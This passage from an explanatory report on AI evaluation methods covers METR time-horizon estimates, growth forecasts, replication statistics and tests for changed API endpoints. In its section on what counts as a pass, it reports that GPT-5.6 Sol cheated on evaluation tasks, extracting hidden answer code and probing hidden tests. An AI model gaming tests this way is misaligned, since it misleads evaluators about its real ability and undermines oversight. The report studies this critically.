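where one unit is the amount of noise already in the data. Setting λ to −1 removes that noise. For Opus 4.6 the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36% less, which implies that one extra unit of noise lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. But individual simulations with about that much extra noise ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, and nobody can observe whether the relation holds when λ is negative. Barry considers a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% possible. The table shows what each change does to Opus 4.6, with some values calculated back from his percentage changes.

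| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| One slope for all systems | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

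All of these changes lower the 50% horizon, but at least one other plausible change raises it. METR ignores human attempts that fail. If someone works on a task for six hours and gives up, the task probably takes longer than six hours, so ignoring the attempt makes the task look too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

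A horizon also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software on a small set of real repairs. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for the whole suite, a 12-hour horizon measured against contractors would be 40 minutes to 2.4 hours measured against people who know the code.

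### Replacing the straight line

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their starting point was the shared-slope version that had done best in Barry's test. In place of the straight line in log human time, their Model 1 has a flexible curve f:

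log odds of success = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t).

Here αⱼ is the ability of system j. The curve f is a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and it cannot fall as tasks get longer. All 26 systems share the same f. Barry had also tried splines, but fitting a separate one to each system did not beat the shared slope.

As in other item response models, the data do not determine the location and scale of f. Nguyen and Fithian therefore require f(log₂ t) to equal log₂ t for both the shortest and the longest task. They estimate the shape of f between those two points from the results.

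Their Model 2 also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty:

difficulty of task i = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect,

log odds of success = αⱼ − β × difficulty of task i.

The family and task effects are random, and their variances can change with task length. Nguyen and Fithian find a system's horizon by averaging its success probability over the range of difficulties expected at each length, then taking the length at which that average is 50%.

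Model 2 also allows for overdispersion, with a beta-binomial distribution for each pairing of system and task. This is necessary because 83% of the pairings had the same result in every repeat, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every task of the same length were equally hard and the repeats were independent. For example, METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore predicts success on a random task of a given length much better than on a particular one.

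Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They used the log score, the Brier score and two scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The 50% horizon score gives a penalty of 0.5 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and for each success on a longer one. The 80% horizon score gives a penalty of 0.8 for each such failure and 0.2 for each such success. The published horizon scores average over success rates within 5 percentage points of each target. Both new models scored better than the shared-slope version in all 12 combinations of the four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families.

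The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, the shared-slope version and the two new models gave nearly the same curves, so the new models do little to determine the horizon of a system like Opus 4.6. The test also held out tasks rather than systems, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict the results of a system left out of the fitting data.

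The curve f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 2-minute task. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. If 30-minute tasks were harder than 2-minute tasks by only as much as 2-hour tasks are harder than 1-hour tasks, the gain in ability that doubles one system's horizon from 1 hour to 2 hours would multiply another's by 15, from 2 minutes to 30 minutes.

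Comparisons of horizons in that range are therefore unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities αⱼ as well. After rescaling, these match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart is a good record of relative ability on this suite, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

None of these models explains why longer tasks are harder for AI systems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both METR's logistic curve and a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the systems similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, so a good fit is weak evidence that either curve describes how AI systems fail.

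### What counts as a pass

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended more on how its runs were scored than on the curve fitted to them. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it submitted intermediate answers to reveal the hidden tests.

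| Treatment of attempts that cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, while the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. It also assumes that the system would have done as well on those attempts as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting the cheating attempts as failures has a clearer interpretation, because it measures how often the system solves a task within the rules. But it understates the ability of a system that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly.

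METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the system was not far beyond its competitors. More repeats would not have resolved the disagreement between the figures, because it is about the definition of success.

### Can the data tell growth curves apart?

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the system's release date, which implies a constant doubling time. It estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the fitting method does not build in the growth.

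The trend is more certain than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. Kwa and colleagues found that errors are strongly correlated between systems, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the horizons together. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

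However, an error that affects only long tasks would change the trend, because the horizons of recent systems depend mainly on long tasks. Barry's noise correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 36% reduction for Opus 4.6 is equivalent to 84 days of progress. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have introduced bias by assigning its more skilled people to the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out.

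Critics of METR's forecasts argue that the data are compatible with growth that is steady, speeding up or levelling off. Small differences in the shape of the curve lead to large differences in the forecasts. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and assumes that the next doubling takes 131 days.

| Each later doubling takes | Time to reach 167 hours (a working month) | Time to reach 2,000 hours (a working year) |
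|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| The same time | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% more time than the one before | 1.6 years | 3.7 years |

Over five doublings, the accelerating curve stays within about 25% of a steady exponential with the same start and end. The margin of error for an individual horizon is typically a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat smaller when METR compares two systems. Recent data alone therefore can't reliably distinguish the two curves.

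METR answers that the full record is much longer. It says on its time-horizons page that an exponential fits the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). It rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it sees no sign of slowing. It also notes that small differences in the early data could imply very different upper limits for such a curve.

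This is a good argument against linear growth. Over 14 doublings, roughly the increase from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 9 hours, the accelerating curve in the table would differ from a steady exponential by up to a factor of 5.7, which should be visible. But the oldest horizons are also uncertain. Kwa says that GPT-2's horizon could be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds without much effect on the average slope. This sixfold range is as large as the gap between the two curves, so it could affect whether growth appears to have accelerated.

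A single exponential doesn't describe the recent results well either. METR estimates the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The shorter recent estimates could reflect gradual acceleration or a single change of pace. The absence of slowing so far is weak evidence against future slowing, since a curve that levels off looks exponential at first. Kwa accepts that growth may eventually become faster than exponential and that there is little data on how much faster. In one forecasting model, changing only the assumption about how much faster moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

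One forecast has already turned out too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. That result favours the faster recent trend over the long-run one, although The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take at least 16 hours.

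Evidence from outside the time-horizon suite also suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026, METR published a study of internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study found that the company's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If such an index rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, as the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's model do, the horizon's doubling time would have roughly halved.

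The result depends on which systems the analyst includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that Anthropic's public models alone fit one sudden jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that its unreleased models do not. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The case for faster progress since 2024 is fairly strong, but the data don't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

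### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR stopped adding systems to the Time Horizon 1.1 chart after Mythos Preview. It published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR also asked AI systems to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the results useful.

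Longer tasks bring horizons such as 16 hours back within the range of the data, but they also add uncertainty. Paying several people to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so more of the human times have to be estimated. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation between human time and difficulty, which is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, may be unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours, which a straight-line model would not reveal.

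Even a well-measured horizon applies only to similar work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that take people two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, but this is a rough calculation from two broad groups of tasks. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A forecast for one of these jobs needs results from that kind of job, because difficulty depends on more than how long the work takes a person.

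## Repeating another group's evaluation and reporting one's own

A second group can check an evaluation by reanalysing its stored outputs, by rerunning it, or by testing the same claim on new tasks.

In a reanalysis, the second group scores the original outputs again and repeats the calculations. If the original method gives a different number, there is a mistake in the report or the code. If the numbers match but another reasonable method leads to a different conclusion, the conclusion depends on a choice of method that the data did not determine. A reanalysis needs no new runs, but it can't reveal mistakes in how the original group collected the outputs.

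In a rerun, the second group keeps the tasks, prompts, harness and settings, and collects new outputs. A different result doesn't prove that the original group made a mistake, because it could come from chance, a setting missing from the original report, or a change in the model.

Testing the claim on new tasks or with new prompts shows whether it holds more widely. If a rerun succeeds but the result differs on new tasks, the original result was right for its own tasks but does not generalize. The model may have seen the old tasks in training, or the new ones may be harder. If nobody has rerun the original tasks, a failure on new ones is difficult to interpret, because the original result may have been wrong. It makes sense to start with the reanalysis, which also takes the least work.

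### When two scores agree

Suppose one group runs 500 tasks once each and reports 62%, and a second group reruns the same tasks and gets 57%. If the run-to-run variance is 0.096, as in the 100-task example, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% intervals are 59.3% to 64.7% and 54.3% to 59.7%. The intervals overlap, but this does not show that the results agree.

The difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.096/500), or 2.0 points, so its 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. This interval excludes zero, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone. In this design, the 95% intervals for the two individual scores overlap until the scores are 5.4 points apart, but a difference of 3.8 points is enough to be statistically significant.

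Treating a non-significant difference as agreement is also a mistake. If the second group had scored 61%, the interval for the difference would run from −2.8 to 4.8 points, which is compatible with both no change and a drop of 4 points.

To show that two results match, the second group needs an equivalence test. Before the rerun, the group chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for its purpose. It then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, testing each direction at the 5% significance level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The table uses a margin of 3 points.

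| Runs of each task, per group | Scores | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% and 57% | 1.2 to 8.8 | 1.8 to 8.2 | Different |
| 1 | 62% and 61% | −2.8 to 4.8 | −2.2 to 4.2 | Inconclusive |
| 5 | 62% and 61% | −0.7 to 2.7 | −0.4 to 2.4 | Equivalent |

No result could have passed this test with one run of each task, because the 90% interval extends 3.2 points on either side even when the scores are identical. With five runs of each task, two identical systems have a 92% chance of passing.

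If the second group uses 500 new tasks, the between-task variance of 0.144 also adds uncertainty to the difference between the two groups' scores. Even with unlimited repeats, that difference has a standard error of √(2 × 0.144/500), or 2.4 points. Its 90% interval extends 3.9 points either side, so two separate sets of 500 tasks can reveal a large discrepancy but can't establish equivalence within 3 points.

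Two different models can have the same average score but pass different tasks, so comparing results task by task provides a further check. In the running example, two runs of the same system disagree on about 19% of tasks (2 × 0.096), or 96 out of 500. If the original run and the rerun disagree on 150 tasks, the system has probably changed, even if both runs scored 60%.

### Why hosted models are hard to rerun

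Many evaluations use a model that a provider hosts. The evaluator sends requests to the provider's servers and can't see which weights, software or hardware produced each reply.

The provider can change any of these without changing the model's name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If those requests had succeeded half as often as usual, a score of 60% would have fallen to about 55%. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Its public changelog recorded the switch, but an evaluator who didn't read it could have attributed the new model's results to the old one.

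Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months to measure how common such changes are (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were spread evenly, an endpoint would have a 15% chance of changing within ten weeks and a 58% chance within a year. Of the 37, 34 were in open-weight models and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed.

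Two providers can also serve the same open model differently. One may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization), or set a lower limit on input length. Rerunning an evaluation therefore requires knowing the provider as well as the model.

Providers also retire models. Sarkar's ranking of eight open models used runs from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight and six other models that the study mentions. Sarkar concludes that nobody can run the study again as specified. Because the models are open, another group may still be able to download the weights and run them on its own machines, but it wouldn't know whether the original endpoint had served them the same way.

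### Testing whether an endpoint has changed

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two endpoints give answers from the same distribution. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference. The reference can be the published weights on the auditor's own machine, or answers that the same endpoint gave last month. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

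average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the endpoint − 2 × average similarity between the two.

This statistic is zero on average if the distributions are the same. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of a model, at a false alarm rate of 5%. (Watermarking slightly alters a model's choice of words so that others can recognize its text.) It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. An audit cost less than a dollar. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released, compared with the one or two that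 chance alone would produce.

Later methods need fewer or shorter answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that takes only one answer per prompt from the endpoint and ranks it against about 100 answers from a local copy of the reference model. If the endpoint serves the same model, every rank is equally likely.

Log probability tracking, the method behind the count of 37 changes, sends only the letter "x" and requests one token. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

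B3IT, a method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, needs only the text of the answers. The auditor looks for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. A shift of 0.05 in the gap between the two tokens' logits changes a 50% probability to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. At the lowest temperature, a tied prompt therefore gives varying answers until the model changes slightly, after which the answer is nearly always the same.

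To check for a change, the auditor sends five tied prompts three times each. If nothing has changed, a tied prompt has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer three times, but the chance that all five do so is 0.1%.

The table compares the tests by AUC, which here is the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. The cost is for checking one endpoint hourly for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

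| Test | What the endpoint must return | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The figures for B3IT come from a later experiment with more models and some smaller changes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. In that experiment, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

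In a trial on 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days, B3IT detected eight lasting changes, including the switch at Together AI. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The trial used different endpoints and a different threshold, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common.

None of these tests measures whether the benchmark score has changed. In one case that log probability tracking flagged, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The two cheapest tests also use only the first token, so they could miss a provider cutting long answers short. All of these tests are best run before and after an evaluation, as a warning that something has changed. If they detect no change and a rerun still gives a different score, the harness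 or the settings are more likely causes.

### Do published scores survive a rerun?

Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models, one per developer, with scores from its own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest were for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta had reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67.0%, and for Mistral Large, whose published score was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

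This is good evidence against large exaggerations but weaker evidence against small ones. The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the 90% interval for even the most precise comparison extends 3.3 points on either side, and none of the eight could have passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. These standard errors are approximate because they leave out the developers' own sampling error but appear to include variation between questions, which mostly cancels when both groups use the same questions.

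Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference over the seven was 1.1 points. (Mistral's score came from a third party.) The developers' higher scores may be due to chance, or developers may know which settings suit their own models.

Academic claims about training methods have held up less well. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models that researchers had trained to reason better about mathematics. The original papers had used different harnesses, temperatures and numbers of runs, from 1 to 64. The re-evaluation used one harness and one type of GPU, and averaged ten runs on each of the smaller benchmarks. The table gives each model's gain over the model it was trained from, in percentage points. AIME'24 and AIME'25 are consecutive years' editions of the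 same exam, with 30 problems each.

| Model | Further training | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker | Imitation of worked solutions | 18.2 | 18.7 |

The paper that introduced the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Given the spread between runs, the 95% interval for Open-RS1's gain on AIME'24 is roughly −5 to 5 points. This excludes the reported gains, so the rerun contradicts the original claim.

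LIMR's gain survived the rerun but disappeared on the next year's problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting. Alternatively, the new problems may have been too hard to show a difference, since the starting model solved only 8.7% of them. OpenThinker's gain was about as large on the new problems as on the old ones.

Some of the paper's negative verdicts are too harsh. One of its main charts compares the models' averages with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. The model STILL-3 averaged 34.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for its starting model. The paper reports no significant improvement, although the 95% interval for the gain on these 30 problems is 1.5 to 10.5 points. The paper's broader conclusion still looks right for STILL-3, which gained less than 2 points on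 each of the other five benchmarks.

In the rerun, the average score of one Open-RS model on AIME'24 also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Switching between two harnesses left one model's score unchanged at 26.6% and lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. With only three runs per harness, that 4.5-point drop has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain it.

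### One study's audit of itself

Sarkar's self-audit, published in September 2026, shows how much reanalysing the same outputs can change the results. Eight models had listed the rules and conditions in each prompt. The study measured how much a model's lists overlapped when it read the same prompt again.

Sarkar had tested some model-prompt pairs in more than one round. An analyst could keep the results from either the round with the larger budget or the earliest round. Both rules are reasonable, and the one used in the original analysis was not recorded. Switching rules changed the results of four of the eight models and the ranks of three. The share of pairs in which a model returned exactly the same items every time fell from 27.6% to 20.5%.

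Another result depended on whether a tolerance was relative or absolute. The study measured how many runs it took for a model's average to settle within 0.05 of its final value. The documentation described this tolerance as relative, meaning 5% of the average number of items, but the code used 0.05 of an item. Of 98 pairs, 80 settled before the last run under the relative tolerance, but only 50 did under the absolute one.

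An earlier version of the study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The most likely cause was a 60-second time limit in the study's own software, which recorded every slower reply as a failed connection. Sarkar tested 11 current models with ample room for their answers, and all of them replied correctly. One took 78 seconds, so the 60-second limit would have caused it to be recorded as unavailable. Sarkar withdrew the claim, but the original models have been retired, so nobody can now confirm the cause.

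Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained well supported. The audit covers one small study of an unusual task, so this proportion may not hold for other studies. It was possible only because the study had saved 293 complete outputs. With summary tables alone, nobody could have tried the other rules after the models became unavailable.

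### What official guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary draft guidance that was open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each task as well as averages, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

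In a comment on the draft, a Princeton University group that includes Rabanser and Kapoor argues that it pays too little attention to reliability. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a developer can fix or avoid failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. The group also warns that faulty answer keys distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. For example, a model that is confident and right will look overconfident if the key is wrong.

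In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, issued its own guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*. It recommends several runs per task, within the evaluator's budget, and is more specific than the other two about records. Evaluators should keep full logs and note the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings. The document excludes agents and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't define how close two scores must be to count as a successful replication.

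The document advises evaluators to choose prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks and report results only on the rest, so that they can't pick whichever settings happened to do well on the reported tasks. It doesn't spell out that, with 500 tasks run once each, this raises the standard error for generalized accuracy from 2.2 points to between 4.0 and 4.9. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a smaller tuning set would often be better.

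It also recommends checking for a badly served model by comparing early results with the developer's published score, and suggests using an exploratory set, which it elsewhere describes as perhaps two to five tasks. The score on five tasks has a standard error of about 22 points, so the comparison would catch only a nearly useless model. Also, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the score matches the published one no longer has an independent result. Log probability tracking or B3IT would be a better check, provided someone saved reference answers from the endpoint earlier.

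*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says its proposals are consistent with both the NIST draft and the network's document. The proposals also apply to evaluations that are not automated.

### What to publish

The network's document describes preregistration (writing down and agreeing on methods before collecting data) as best practice. For a replication, the plan should include the estimand and the equivalence margin. The table lists what to publish afterwards.

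| Publish | Reason |
|---|---|
| The result of every run of every task, with the full output where possible | Others can calculate the run-to-run variance, choose another estimand or mark the answers again. The outputs remain available after the provider retires the model. |
| Model version, provider and dates of the runs | Providers change and redirect endpoints without changing the name. |
| A few dozen saved answers from the endpoint to fixed short prompts | Another group can later test whether the endpoint has changed. |
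| Exact prompts, including the system prompt and chat template | Small differences in wording or format can change the score. |
| Harness version, tools, and limits on time and output | A 60-second limit can make a working model look unavailable. |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and other settings | The same model can have different success probabilities under different settings. |
| Hardware, numerical precision and serving software, where known | These can change the output even at temperature 0. |
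| The grader, its version and its decisions | Others can separate the grader's errors from the model's. |
| Excluded tasks and runs, with reasons, and the treatment of timeouts and cheating | Leaving out failures raises the score, and METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold with the treatment of cheating. |
| Analysis code | The code may differ from its description, and an error such as the one METR corrected in its own fitting program can affect every result. |
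| Every prompt, setting and analysis tried, with its result | The best of ten equally good prompts, each run once on 500 tasks, will on average look 2.1 points better than it is. |

Some evaluators can't publish the outputs, because the questions would then end up in the training data of later models. They can still publish a table of results that identifies the tasks only by number. For the 100-task example, the table would contain 500 ones and zeros. Another group could use these to recalculate the mean, both variances and pass^5, and anyone with access to the tasks could compare a rerun with the original results for each task.
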